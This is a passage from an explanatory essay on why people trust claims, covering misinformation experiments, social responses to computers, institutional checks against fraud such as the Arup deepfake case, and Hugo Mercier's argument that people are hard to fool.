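Default acceptance is therefore a starting point that evidence can change. Like a sign-stimulus response, it is fast, and people accept a plausible statement without deciding to. But it is easier to correct than the response of the goose, which keeps pulling after her egg is gone. People may not accept a claim if it is implausible, if it conflicts with what they know, or if they have a good reason to listen carefully. The experiments can't rule out that people believe a claim for a few hundred milliseconds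 before rejecting it, but such a brief belief would matter little to anyone with time to think.

How well a correction works is less clear once someone has accepted a claim and drawn conclusions from it. People often continue to rely on inaccurate information after a credible retraction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. For example, someone who learns a day after a phone call that the caller was not from her bank will stop believing that he was, but she may still have the impression that her account is unsafe, without remembering that it came from him.

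## How learning, reflection and institutions change trust

Reflection, learning or a bank rule could each protect the woman who gets a call from a fraudster posing as her bank. She might stop for a few seconds and see that the story makes no sense, or recognise the trick because she had heard about it months earlier. Her bank might also hold any large payment to a new account until a member of staff has rung her back. Such a rule may take years to adopt, but once in place it works in minutes. Reflection and learning change how she responds to the caller, while the bank's rule protects her even if she responds the same way.

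### Stopping to think

To test whether reflection helps, researchers usually show people true and false news headlines and ask which are which. A reader can catch more false headlines by calling everything false, so the better studies measure discrimination separately from response bias. Discrimination is how well someone tells true headlines from false ones, and response bias is a tendency to answer "true" or "false" regardless of the headline.

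*Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled the raw data from 31 American experiments, in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgements about whether headlines were true or false. People classified 68% of the headlines correctly. On average they had no bias towards answering "true" or "false", though people who know that some of the headlines are fake may be warier than usual.

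Many of these people had also taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. (If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, not 10.) High scorers were better at telling true headlines from false. The estimated effect was 0.66, on a scale where the average person's discrimination was 1.19, and no other factor in the main analysis had a stronger effect. Education had almost no effect on discrimination (0.07), though more educated people were slightly more inclined to call headlines true. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* notes that studies in many other countries have also linked high scores to better discernment.

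These are correlations, and people who are good at puzzles may also know more or try harder. Experiments that change how people approach the task are better evidence that thinking itself helps. The result in the title of *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* suggests one reason fraudsters tell victims to act within minutes. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* reports two studies in which repetition did less to make headlines seem accurate if people had considered whether they were true when they first saw them.

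Reminding people to think about accuracy also affects what they pass on. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, combined 20 of their own experiments, with 26,863 participants. A typical prompt asked people to rate the accuracy of one unrelated headline before they said what they would share. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average intention to share false headlines was 0.341 without a prompt and 0.309 with one, while for true headlines it barely changed (0.396 and 0.404). The gap between true and false headlines grew by about 70%, but only from 0.055 to 0.095. The experiments measured sharing, not belief. Pennycook and Rand think that people can often tell that a headline is false but aren't thinking about accuracy when they decide to share it.

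Encouraging people to doubt false claims can also make them doubt true ones. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. People held fewer false beliefs afterwards, but they also became more sceptical of accurate information. In *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism*, tips for reading cancer news cut the share of people who rated a false headline as accurate from 28% to 23%, but also raised some doubt about accurate headlines.

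Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how common false headlines are. Suppose tips lead a reader to reject five more of every 100 false headlines and two more of every 100 true ones. Nearly all the experiments in Sultan and colleagues' analysis used equal numbers of each, and under those conditions she would judge more headlines correctly overall. But if only one headline in ten is false, she will reject five more false headlines and 18 more true ones for every thousand she reads. That may still be worthwhile if the false headlines are about cancer treatment and the true ones are about celebrities.

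A more basic objection to relying on reflection is that people who reason well may use that skill to defend their own side. The American legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues gave people a table of figures, supposedly from a study of gun control, and asked what the figures showed, which took some arithmetic to work out. People who were good with numbers did better than others when the right answer suited their politics, but no better when it didn't.

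Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the experiment with 2,355 Americans and five topics, including gun control. People were about 9 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their side. But those who were good with numbers did better by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited their side.

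The objection still has some force, because careful thinking doesn't seem to make people impartial. Sultan and colleagues found that people were more inclined to call a headline true when it suited their politics, and that this tendency was slightly stronger among those who did well on the puzzles. Careful thinkers are still better at telling true headlines from false ones, so it would be odd to conclude that thinking makes people worse judges.

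Thinking also can't supply information that a person lacks. The woman on the phone may work out that a real bank would not ask her to move her savings, but she can't work out by thinking alone whether the caller is employed there. Sultan and colleagues found that people were better at judging headlines when they could see the sources (an effect of 0.44), which they could not have learned by thinking longer.

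### Learning what a salesman is doing

In 1994, the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed that people build up "persuasion knowledge" over their lives by learning what persuaders want, which tactics they use and how to cope with them. A customer who takes a compliment at face value may like the salesman more. Once she has learned that salesmen use compliments to sell things, she will see the same compliment as an attempt to make a sale, and she may like him less for it.

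A sign stimulus is supposed to keep its effect whatever the animal has learned, but learning can reverse a cue's effect on human trust. There is some evidence that people use what they have learned. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) describes focus groups in which 109 people explained how they decide whether to trust a website. One of their usual rules of thumb was to look for signs that somebody was trying to persuade them, such as advertising.

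Teachers can speed up this learning. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* reports benefits from teaching people to recognise manipulation techniques, including emotional language and false dichotomies. One of its examples of a false dichotomy is "People are either part of the solution or they are part of the problem." But recognising a technique doesn't prove that a message is false, since an upsetting account of a patient's treatment in hospital may use emotional language and be accurate.

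To learn from experience, people need to find out when they were wrong. A shopper whose turquoise ring turns her finger green learns that a high price doesn't guarantee quality, but one whose ring is merely overpriced may never discover it. People who doubt an honest caller and hang up often don't discover their mistake either. Learning therefore works best against tricks that are common, that victims clearly recognize afterwards, and that don't change much.

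### Politeness towards computers

Social responses to computers are a good test of whether experience matters. In the early 1990s Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, and his colleagues argued that people apply social rules to computers without meaning to, a theory known as "computers are social actors". *Talking body* summarises early findings, including that people preferred computers that flattered them and thought better of a computer when the experimenter had labelled it a teammate.

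People are kinder about someone's work when that person asks for their opinion, and one experiment tested whether they treat computers the same way. A desktop computer taught each student 20 facts about American culture, gave a test and then praised its own teaching. Ten students rated its performance on the same machine, and ten others did so on an identical one in the next room. The average rating was 5.6 out of 9 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other. Students who answered on the same machine seemed to be sparing the computer's feelings, although it had no face or voice and never called itself "I".

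Nass and his colleague Byron Reeves explained such results much as the strong form of the sign-stimulus claim explains trust. They argued that the human brain evolved when only living things behaved socially, so it responds to social cues automatically, whatever produces them. They said this was true of "all people", regardless of age or knowledge. They also wrote that belief is automatic but disbelief is not, which is close to Gilbert's view of how people process statements.

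Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people at a Dutch university, following the original scripts. The average rating was 5.7 in both groups. The original difference between the groups was very large, roughly 1.6 standard deviations, while hers was −0.03. A sample this size could easily miss a difference of 0.2 or 0.3, so some politeness may remain, but far less than in the original experiment.

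The new computer behaved as the old one had, so if the cue alone had produced the response, it should have done so again. Thirty years is also far too short for the human brain to have evolved. The obvious explanation is that the two groups had different experience with computers. The original students used computers mainly for word processing and email, and one that talked about its own teaching was new to them. Heyselaar's participants, who were 23 on average, had grown up with the internet.

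The replication can't show that this happened. The 1994 experiment had only ten people in each group, so its result may have been partly or wholly due to chance, in which case there was less politeness to lose. Heyselaar also suggests that her participants may have assumed the two computers shared data, and so been polite on both. Both groups gave about the same ratings as the polite group in 1994, which fits this explanation fairly well, although comparisons between different samples are weak evidence. Even the original experiment didn't show that people trusted what the computer told them, because people can rate a computer kindly without believing it.

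A fixed response should depend little on experience, so a response that appears in one generation but not the next doesn't qualify. It may still have begun as an automatic response. Herring gull chicks first peck at a red patch without having learned to, but they also peck less once they have seen it too often.

### Why new devices might bring it back

The politeness could have faded for two reasons, which lead to different predictions about chatbots. People may have got used to desktop computers, much as Schleidt's turkeys got used to geese but stayed wary of rarer shapes. In that case they might still respond socially to a machine with a new kind of voice. Or people may have realized that a computer has no feelings to hurt, and that lesson should carry over to any machine, even a charming one.

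Heyselaar favours novelty as the explanation for why people respond socially to machines. She notes that people did so with a talking navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot asking for help in 2016, but not with a text chatbot in 2003 or robots in 2021. The dates make this explanation less persuasive, because it isn't obvious why a chatbot was already familiar in 2003 when a robot was still new in 2016. Unless researchers measure novelty separately, they can call a device new whenever it gets a social response and familiar whenever it doesn't. Studies that follow the same people over time avoid this problem. In one that Heyselaar cites, people talked to a chatbot "friend" for three weeks, and their ratings of its intimacy, believability and likability fell with each conversation.

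*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* gives two reasons to expect people to respond socially to the latest chatbots: the technology is still emerging, and it provides richer social cues than a desktop computer could. These responses should fade as people get used to chatbots if novelty is the main reason, but they may last if the main reason is the richer cues. Companies also keep changing their chatbots, so users may have only a few months to get used to one version before the next is released.

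Other researchers think that people are learning a separate set of habits for machines. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a revision of the theory in which users gradually replace their human social scripts with scripts for media. In *One size fits all?*, people treated robots less considerately than they treat other people, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots. Learned scripts for machines can also contain mistakes; for example, someone who has stopped being polite to computers may still assume that a computer's output is never made up.

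### Checks that work when everyone is fooled

Reflection and learning make a person harder to fool. An institutional check is a rule or organisation that tests claims independently of any one person's trust, so it can work even when the people involved are completely convinced.

Requiring two people to approve a payment makes it much safer only if they don't make the same mistake for the same reason. Suppose a fake message from a company's chief financial officer would convince six employees in ten, and one convinced employee can send the money. The fraud works 60% of the time. If a second employee must approve the payment and judges the message for herself, both have to believe it, and the fraud works 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). But if she sees her colleague's signature and assumes he has checked, the second approval adds almost no protection.

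A call-back rule works better. Before paying, an employee must call the chief financial officer on a number from the company's own directory. Even if a fake message convinces the employee, the real officer will say that he never sent it. If employees skip the call one time in twenty, a message that convinces all of them can succeed at most 5% of the time.

Courts and scientific journals use versions of the same idea. A witness may charm the jury, but the opposing lawyer has a reason to look for flaws in his testimony and can ask questions he would rather avoid. If the witness swears he was in London, a Paris hotel bill for the same night will count against him however honest he sounds. In peer review, researchers who did not write a paper assess it for the journal and can ask for changes or recommend rejection. But a lawyer may make an honest witness look shifty, and reviewers can miss invented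 data because they seldom repeat an experiment.

### The Arup fraud

In January 2024, fraudsters stole about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. According to the University of Hong Kong's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam*, an employee in Hong Kong received a message that seemed to come from the firm's British office and mentioned a confidential transaction. He suspected phishing, but his doubts ended after he joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like his colleagues.

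Everyone else on the call was fake. Police told reporters that the fraudsters had made deepfakes from video and audio of the real people found online, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). One deepfake was of the chief financial officer. The employee sent 200 million Hong Kong dollars in 15 transfers, which Business Insider India reports went to five accounts. The money was gone by the time police received a report on 29 January. According to Dezeen's *Arup victim of multimillion-dollar deepfake video scam in Hong Kong*, Arup later confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images, and said that "none of our internal systems were compromised".

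The employee noticed the warning sign in the first message, so he was not simply credulous. Fortune (2024) also reports that he had suspicions and put them aside. The video call must then have looked like strong confirmation, because until recently nobody could have faked several colleagues on one call. In the terms used for eggs and cuckoos, this was mimicry rather than exaggeration, since there is no evidence that the fake officer was more impressive than the real one.

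His mistake was to let the people he suspected of fraud supply the evidence that cleared them. The same people were behind both the message and the call, which he took as a second source. Press accounts of the case don't mention a second approval, a call-back or a hold on payments to unfamiliar accounts. Arup may have had no such rules, or it may have had them and they failed. Its statement about its internal systems doesn't settle this, because an authorised employee can send money without anyone breaking into a computer.

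| Check | What happened | Would it have stopped the fraud? |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's own suspicion | It arose at the first message and disappeared during the call | Yes, if he had followed it up through another channel |
| The video call | He treated it as confirmation | No, it was part of the fraud |
| An unexpected question during the call | No account mentions one | Probably, since the fakes could not answer |
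| A second approval | No account mentions one | Only if the second person checked independently |
| A call-back on a number from the company's records | No account mentions one | Almost certainly, if he had made it before the first transfer |
| A hold on payments to unfamiliar accounts | No account mentions one | Only if someone had used the time to check |

Asking a question is the least reliable of these checks for the future, because a fake that can answer in real time would not be exposed by silence. Police said the video was pre-recorded and involved no dialogue with the employee, so a question like "What did we discuss on Tuesday?" should have gone unanswered.

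Ashraf (2026), in *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, argues that companies should spend less effort on teaching people to spot fakes and more on checks at the moment of decision. He cites an estimate that people identify deepfakes correctly only about 55.5% of the time. Ashraf runs a technology company and is recommending his own procedure, and he applies it in detail only to the Arup case. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact percentage, because a call-back would have protected Arup however good or bad its employee was at spotting fakes.

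### Whether good belief depends on the environment

In *Bad Beliefs*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2022) makes a similar argument about belief in general. He asks why people reject what experts have established about climate change, evolution and vaccines. He thinks they mostly reason well from bad inputs, contrary to the usual view that they reason badly. They are like a tourist who gets lost because pranksters have altered his map.

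Levy argues that people can check very little on their own. Even scientists take most of their science from other scientists. People therefore have to decide whom to believe, so they look for signs of expertise, such as qualifications, a good track record and the agreement of other experts. He considers this a rational use of evidence because such signs usually go with knowledge. But people can fake these signs, so a careful person may trust the wrong source for the same sort of reason that leads someone else to trust the right one.

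Levy calls the faking of these signs "epistemic pollution". In one of his examples, opponents of climate science set up a body whose name and reports closely imitated those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In another, drug companies worked with the publisher Elsevier to produce promotional material that looked like peer-reviewed journals. Such fakes mislead some people and, when others expose them, make real journals look suspect too. Levy proposes managing the environment, for example by making it harder for non-experts to look like experts. He accepts that better education would help somewhat but thinks it shouldn't be the main focus.

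The headline experiments give him some support. People judged better when they could see the source, and more years of education hardly helped. But people inclined to think analytically did clearly better, which suggests that individual differences matter too. These experiments can't show whether individual differences or the environment matters more, because they mostly compare people reading the same headlines in the same country. To measure the effect of the environment, researchers would have to compare similar people in places where signs of expertise differ in reliability.

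Simpson and Handfield (2025), in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, agree with Levy that improving the environment usually does more good than training individuals. They object to Levy's claim that it is rational to defer to people because they count as authorities. They imagine a cult member whose leader has predicted the end of the world. The date passes, the leader announces a new one, and an outsider tells the member that he has joined a cult. The member can't check the leader's astronomy, but he can see that the excuse is too convenient, and he ought to stop deferring.

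Simpson and Handfield also ask who would clean up the information environment by identifying sham journals and experts with conflicts of interest. Nobody can do that by deferring to whoever already looks like an authority, so even a society that relied mainly on good institutions would need some people to question them. Levy replied that they had badly mischaracterised his view and that he does not endorse uncritical deference. If so, the remaining disagreement is mostly about how much questioning is useful and how many people need to do it.

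People inside an institution can also make it less trustworthy. Levy describes a Malaysian university that urged its staff to cite one another's work, which would have raised its standing without improving its research. In a reply to another critic, Catarina Dutilh Novaes, Levy acknowledges that she finds his proposals for looking after the environment in which people form beliefs naive. Her worry is reasonable, because people have a motive to take control of a body that decides who counts as an expert, and whoever controls it can mislead everyone who sensibly relies on it.

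Institutional checks therefore still depend on trust. An employee who makes a call-back has to trust the company directory and the telephone network. A good check moves trust from something a deceiver can easily produce, such as a familiar face on a screen, to something he would find hard or expensive to control. For AI systems, Liao and Sundar similarly propose that the industry adopt signs of trustworthiness that cost something to produce, so that dishonest companies find them harder to fake.

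Checks can become easier to fake, however. Ashraf predicts that as call-backs become common, criminals will learn to intercept them and answer in a cloned voice. A call-back also wouldn't have protected Arup if the real chief financial officer had been the thief, because he would have confirmed the order. To guard against that, a company needs a second approval from somebody who doesn't report to him.

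## The view that people are hard to fool

Companies need call-backs and second approvals because fraudsters sometimes fool careful people. Hugo Mercier, a French cognitive scientist who helped develop the theory of epistemic vigilance, thinks such cases make changing someone's mind look easier than it is. In *How Gullible Are We?* (2017), he reviewed evidence from psychology and social science and argued that people are not "strongly gullible". He extended the argument in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020).

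He defines strong gullibility as a tendency to accept harmful messages out of undue deference to others. This is narrower than credulity. A man who believes a flattering rumour about his football team without evidence is credulous, but he isn't deferring to anyone, so he doesn't count as strongly gullible.

### Why listeners need defences

Mercier's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Communication lasts only if both senders and receivers gain from it on average.
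2. Others would exploit strongly gullible receivers, who would lose by listening and would eventually evolve to stop.
3. Humans have not stopped listening, and depend on communication more than any other ape.
4. Humans must therefore have working checks on what they hear.
5. The record of mass persuasion shows that these checks still work today.

Mercier credits the basic idea to the biologist Richard Dawkins and a colleague. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Mercier explained that animals that got only useless or harmful signals from others would evolve to ignore them, just as cave-dwelling animals may lose their sight.

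Even enemies can communicate if the signal is hard to fake. Some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs approach, which a sick or injured gazelle can't do, so the dogs and the gazelle both avoid a pointless chase. A foetus has no such way to prove how much nourishment it needs. It produces large amounts of hormones to get more from its mother, and she produces large amounts of hormones of her own to limit what it gets, so neither achieves much.

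Mercier thinks human ancestors more likely started out sceptical than gullible. Chimpanzees have little reason to trust one another, and they usually ignore a person who points to show them where something is. If the common ancestor of chimpanzees and humans was similarly sceptical, getting better at checking claims allowed its human descendants to believe more of what they heard.

The words "on average" limit what this argument can prove. Reed warblers lose heavily when they raise a cuckoo, but they still respond to begging calls because most of the chicks that beg are their own. A herring gull chick benefits from pecking at red because the red it sees is usually on a parent's bill. Evolution can therefore preserve a simple response to a simple cue as long as exploitation is rare. To rule out such responses in people, Mercier must also assume that human speakers often gain by misleading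 their listeners. That is plausible, and it is a good reason to expect some checks, but not checks that work against every kind of lie.

Some experimental evidence supports him. When people estimate something like the length of the Nile and then hear someone else's estimate, they move about a third of the way towards it on average. If the other person is equally well informed, they should move halfway, so they are slightly too stubborn.

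His claim that tired and distracted people tend to stop changing their minds is less convincing. He gives the example of prisoners in the Korean War, whose captors starved them, beat them and made them read Mao but won almost no sincere converts. In Gilbert's experiment with crime reports, however, distraction made people more likely to rely on false statements. The prisoners had good reason to distrust their captors, while Gilbert's participants could tell which statements were false only by the colour of the print.

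### What campaigns do to votes

Elections provide the best measurements of mass persuasion, because researchers can randomly choose which voters a campaign contacts. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 existing studies of American campaigns with nine of their own. They estimated that contact in the last two months before a general election changes the choice of about one voter in 800. The highest estimate they thought the evidence could support was one in 175.

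Even face-to-face conversations, which one might expect to work better than leaflets, seem to have little effect near an election. When Kalla and Broockman included their own studies, they estimated that personal contact added 0.58 percentage points to a candidate's support, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.50 to 1.66. Rival campaigns can't easily have cancelled out a larger effect, because a rival would have to know which voters were in the experiment's treatment group and respond only to them.

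Campaigns persuaded people earlier in the year, but the effect faded. This table shows the percentage-point change in support from three campaigns.

| Campaign | Early contact, measured soon afterwards | Early contact, measured later | Contact close to the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | +3.0 | −0.7 | +1.6 |
| Television, governor | +5.4 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Door-to-door visits, Ohio Senate seat | +5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |

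Only the effects in the first column are statistically significant. A researcher who stopped at that column would have concluded that voters are quite easy to persuade.

Campaigns also had clear effects in party primaries and ballot measures. In the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, door-to-door visits raised support for one candidate by about 11 points a week later. The candidates in a primary belong to the same party, so voters can't use party labels to choose between them. Kalla and Broockman think that in general elections, the party label and what voters have already heard from the media leave little for a campaign to add.

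If this explanation is right, the results support Mercier's view less than they first appear to. A voter may ignore a leaflet because she has checked its claims and found them weak, or because she votes for her party whatever anyone tells her. In the second case, a single cue, the party label, has already decided her vote. Following that label may be sensible, since the party usually does represent her views, but it doesn't show that she examines messages carefully. The experiments also measured support for candidates, and someone can believe every word of a leaflet without changing her vote.

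An average near zero can also hide larger effects on a few people. The organisation that worked with Kalla and Broockman ran experiments early in the 2016 campaign to find groups of voters who were open to persuasion, and then focused on those groups. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state this targeting gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than ordinary targeting would have. This estimate depends on stronger assumptions than the randomised experiments do, and Kalla and Broockman warn that it may be a fluke.

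Fraud could be profitable even if people in general are hard to fool, because it needs an even smaller response. Suppose a fraudster emails a million people and one in 10,000 sends him $2,000. He makes $200,000 from 100 victims, who are only 0.01% of the recipients. That share is about a hundred times smaller than the margin of error in the estimate for personal contact, so an experiment of that precision would not detect the effect.

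### What advertising returns

The merchant John Wanamaker supposedly said that half of his advertising money was wasted, but he didn't know which half. *The evolution of trust*, a strategy+business review of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday*, suggests that Mercier would say both halves were wasted.

The measured returns on advertising are low, though not zero. Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) studied 288 consumer brands and estimated that doubling television advertising would raise a typical brand's sales by about 1%. More than 80% of the brands were losing money on the last dollar they spent on advertising, but about a third were making a profit on their advertising as a whole.

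An average can also hide the effect of advertising on some customers. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) ran experiments in which eBay stopped buying search-engine advertisements for some users. The advertisements attracted new and infrequent customers, but the average return was negative because most of the money went on reaching frequent customers, who would have bought from eBay anyway.

An advertisement can be profitable without changing anyone's beliefs. Mercier points out that many brands of toothpaste or milk are almost identical, so a shopper loses nothing by letting a pleasant advertisement decide between them. If he is right, successful advertising is weak evidence that people are gullible. Advertising can also fail because shoppers didn't notice it, so its failure is weak evidence that they are vigilant.

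### Children under the Nazis

Mercier argues that even Nazi propaganda, which seems an obvious counterexample to his view, did little to win Germans over. Harkness (2020), a journalist who spoke to him about the book, summarises his explanation that demagogues have usually succeeded by repression or by taking up ideas that were already popular, and that their propaganda served more to display their power than to persuade.

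Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, found that the indoctrination had a large effect on people who were children at the time, and that the effect remained after more than 50 years of living in postwar Germany. They used German surveys from 1996 and 2006 that included seven questions about Jews. Respondents counted as committed anti-Semites if they gave extreme answers to three of these, including one on whether Jews were partly responsible for their own persecution. The share among people born in the 1930s was 5.8 percentage points higher than the 3.6% among everyone else, after allowing for differences in education and several other characteristics.

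People born in the 1920s also held more negative views of Jews on average, but the men among them were no more likely to be extreme. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that many of the most fanatical young men died in the war. They found that fewer men of that generation survived in places with more anti-Semitic activity, which gives this explanation some support.

Their evidence suggests that schools and youth organisations mattered more than the mass media. The effect was no larger in cities with more radio subscribers, cinema seats or Nazi party members per person. But this conclusion rests partly on ruling out other explanations, because Nazi schooling was the same everywhere and there were no German children without it to compare.

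Voigtländer and Voth compared their survey with votes for anti-Semitic parties between 1890 and 1912, and found that indoctrination had more effect where those parties had once done well. This part of their results fits Mercier's view that propaganda works mainly when it agrees with what people already think.

It doesn't fit completely, however. The estimates imply that even where the anti-Semitic parties had won no votes, people born in the 1930s were 4.3 points more likely than others to be committed anti-Semites. Where the parties had won 10% of the vote, the difference was about 8.3 points. Earlier prejudice therefore strengthened the effect but doesn't seem to have been necessary for it. The first figure is uncertain, because places where no anti-Semitic candidate had stood were counted as places with no votes, and people in some of them may have been prejudiced too. The surveys also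 recorded where people lived when they were surveyed, which may not be where they went to school.

A defender of Mercier could reply that an eight-year-old has few beliefs about Jews to compare with what her teacher says, and usually has good reason to trust teachers. If the radio, the youth leader and the other adults all agree, she has nothing to check the claims against. This seems right, and it explains how indoctrination can succeed without people being very gullible. But it also means that being able to check claims offers people little protection against someone who controls everything they could check them against.

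### How Mercier explains false beliefs

Mercier's first explanation for people's many absurd beliefs is that people often don't act on them. He distinguishes intuitive beliefs, which guide behaviour directly, from reflective beliefs, which people may hold just as confidently but which have little effect on what they do. If a man's wife tells him she will be home tonight, he plans his evening around it. But someone may show no fear while publicly claiming that an all-powerful secret service murders its critics.

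In 2016, the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory held that senior American politicians were abusing children in the basement of a pizza restaurant. According to Harkness, only one believer turned up with a gun, and most did no more than give the restaurant a bad review. Mercier reasons that if people had believed in the abuse the way they believe what they see, they would have tried to stop it. But the restaurant and the people named in the theory also received threats. Mercier accepts that reflective beliefs can do great damage to society, but says they usually do the believer little harm and may even bring status or friends.

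His second explanation is that people often accept a false belief because it justifies something they already want to do or find natural. One example is bloodletting, which European doctors practised for centuries. Mercier says that about a third of the world's cultures have practised it, most of them without ever hearing of Galen, the ancient physician whose authority might seem to explain its use in Europe. He concludes that people find it natural to treat illness by getting something out of the body, and that medical theories came later to justify it. Similarly, many religious converts join a group because they like its members or its way of life, and adopt its doctrines afterwards.

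Finally, he thinks people make more mistakes by trusting too little than by trusting too much. Someone who wrongly refuses to lend a neighbour a drill still has the drill, but may never learn that he has lost a useful friendship. Harkness describes work by the Japanese social scientist Toshio Yamagishi, who found that his most trusting participants were also the best at judging whom to trust, possibly because people who trust others get more chances to find out when they were wrong.

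Misplaced trust and misplaced distrust are hard to count separately. Mercier notes that people who refuse vaccines have usually heard the correct information and rejected it. But many of them have also accepted false information, so an observer could describe the same refusal as too much distrust of doctors or too much trust in a video. The headline experiments don't settle this either, since on average people were no more inclined to call headlines false than true.

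### Old defences in a new environment

Mercier raises one of the main objections himself. Evolution is slow, so checks that worked in small groups might fail against modern marketing and propaganda. He calls this an adaptive lag. People once learned whom to trust through years of face-to-face contact, but now they constantly hear from strangers about things they can't check.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, he compares this to diet. Rich people can now eat almost unlimited calories, but he roughly estimates that even most overweight people eat only about 10% more than they should. He argues that a radically new environment has done less damage than one might expect. But eating slightly too much every day can cause serious illness over the years, so being nearly right on average is not always enough.

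Mercier's better reply is that an unfamiliar environment tends to make people too sceptical. A stranger's advertisement has no history of honesty and is too short for a detailed argument, so people mostly ignore it unless it agrees with what they already think. This reply works well for messages that lack the usual signs of trustworthiness but poorly for messages that fake them, as the video call in the Arup fraud did.

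### Small lies and cheap influence

In *Book Review*, published on Traditions of Conflict, anthropology writer William Buckner accepts that people are not generally gullible, but he thinks Mercier underestimates how often deception works. If people let a small discount or an appealing advertisement decide between similar products, companies can manipulate them. If people reject messages that don't fit their views, they may be credulous towards messages that do, which a deceiver can also exploit.

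Mercier could reply that people are sensibly careless when little is at stake. A shopper who spent an hour comparing identical bottles of milk would lose time worth more than any money a dairy could trick her out of. This reply works less well for thousands of purchases than for one, and it doesn't apply to falsehoods about medicine or money that people want to believe, which may do great harm.

Buckner also uses Mercier's own stories against him. Samuel Thompson, the first person known as a "con man", worked in New York and Philadelphia around 1850. He greeted strangers as if he knew them, complained that nobody trusted anyone any more, and challenged them to trust him with their watches. Some did, and never saw him or the watch again. Mercier describes Thompson's genteel appearance as a coarse cue. Mercier himself once gave 20 euros to a man who claimed to be a doctor who had no money for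 a taxi.

Mercier suggests that Thompson's victims may not have fully trusted him, but feared the embarrassment of openly doubting a man of their own class. On this account, they complied without believing, as many people did in Sah's lottery experiment. Buckner replies that this is why deception is common, since every society has social rules that a dishonest person can exploit. Both points seem correct, so the watch thefts are good evidence that doubt doesn't always protect people, though not that a genteel manner makes them believe.

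He also suggests that vigilance may encourage more elaborate deception. He cites the anthropologist Manvir Singh, who argues that shamans' performances become more impressive as they compete to convince observers of their special powers. Similarly, cuckoo eggs match the host's eggs best where the host is good at rejecting bad copies. Evidence that people detect crude lies therefore doesn't show how well they detect the lies that survive.

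### Frauds, cults and whether the theory can fail

Mercier applies his account of conversion to cults. People join for friendship, status and a sense of belonging, so he thinks ridiculing the doctrine does little to get them out. They need somewhere else to find the same things. This may well explain why people join, but it doesn't show that the beliefs they later adopt are harmless, because a member who has come to trust the leader may give him her house.

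Successful fraud is harder for Mercier to explain as a belief that people don't act on, because victims act on it when they send the money. *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, the page for his book, describes such failures generally as "bugs in otherwise well-functioning cognitive mechanisms". That description fits the Arup employee, since relying on familiar faces usually works, but it also implies that deceivers can find the bugs and exploit them repeatedly.

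Mercier can explain false beliefs in so many ways that it may be unclear what would count as gullibility. He can call a belief reflective if it has no practical effect, say the believer had a motive if it is useful, or say that nobody had to persuade the believer if it seems natural. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Mercier for 80,000 Hours, asked whether this was a bait-and-switch. Mercier largely conceded the point, saying that people are less vigilant about beliefs that hardly matter to them, and that this makes sense.

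The theory can still be shown to be wrong if its predictions are stated in advance. It predicts that a message will rarely persuade people when it contradicts their beliefs, accepting it would leave them worse off, and it comes without good arguments or a source they have reason to trust. Bloodletting partly tests the explanation that people accept some false ideas because those ideas come naturally to them. If Galen's authority had been the main cause, cultures that never heard of him would seldom have bled their sick, but many did.

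Mercier points out that in Milgram's experiments, volunteers who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop before the maximum shock than those who suspected a trick. He would expect this if people's judgement of the situation affected their obedience. But Milgram's team asked about suspicions afterwards, when volunteers who had obeyed had a good reason to claim that they had never believed in the shocks.

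Mercier also admits that some cases don't fit his view. He has no satisfactory explanation for the popularity of homeopathy in France. He suggests that people like to do something about an illness, and that homeopathy is cheap, painless and usually harmless, but the same is true of soup, so this doesn't explain why people choose homeopathy. This admission counts in his favour because it shows that his theory can't be made to explain everything. The lasting effect of Nazi schooling in places where anti-Semitic parties had never won votes is a more serious problem for the claim that persuasion mainly works on people who already agree.

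### What this means for the sign-stimulus comparison

If Mercier is broadly right, three parts of the strong form are wrong. Context should matter, because people consider what a speaker stands to gain, and trust even a brother less when playing poker against him. Experience should matter, because people remember who has been right before. Contrary information should often stop them from believing a claim, because they compare what they hear with what they know. Mercier also denies that a single cue is normally enough for someone to accept a costly claim, although Thompson's manner and the fake doctor's business card show how little may be needed to get a watch or 20 euros.

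His theory doesn't directly cover whether exaggerating a cue strengthens trust. People might check claims well in general and still give too much weight to extreme confidence or fluency. The campaign experiments can't show whether they do, because they didn't vary such cues while keeping the message the same.

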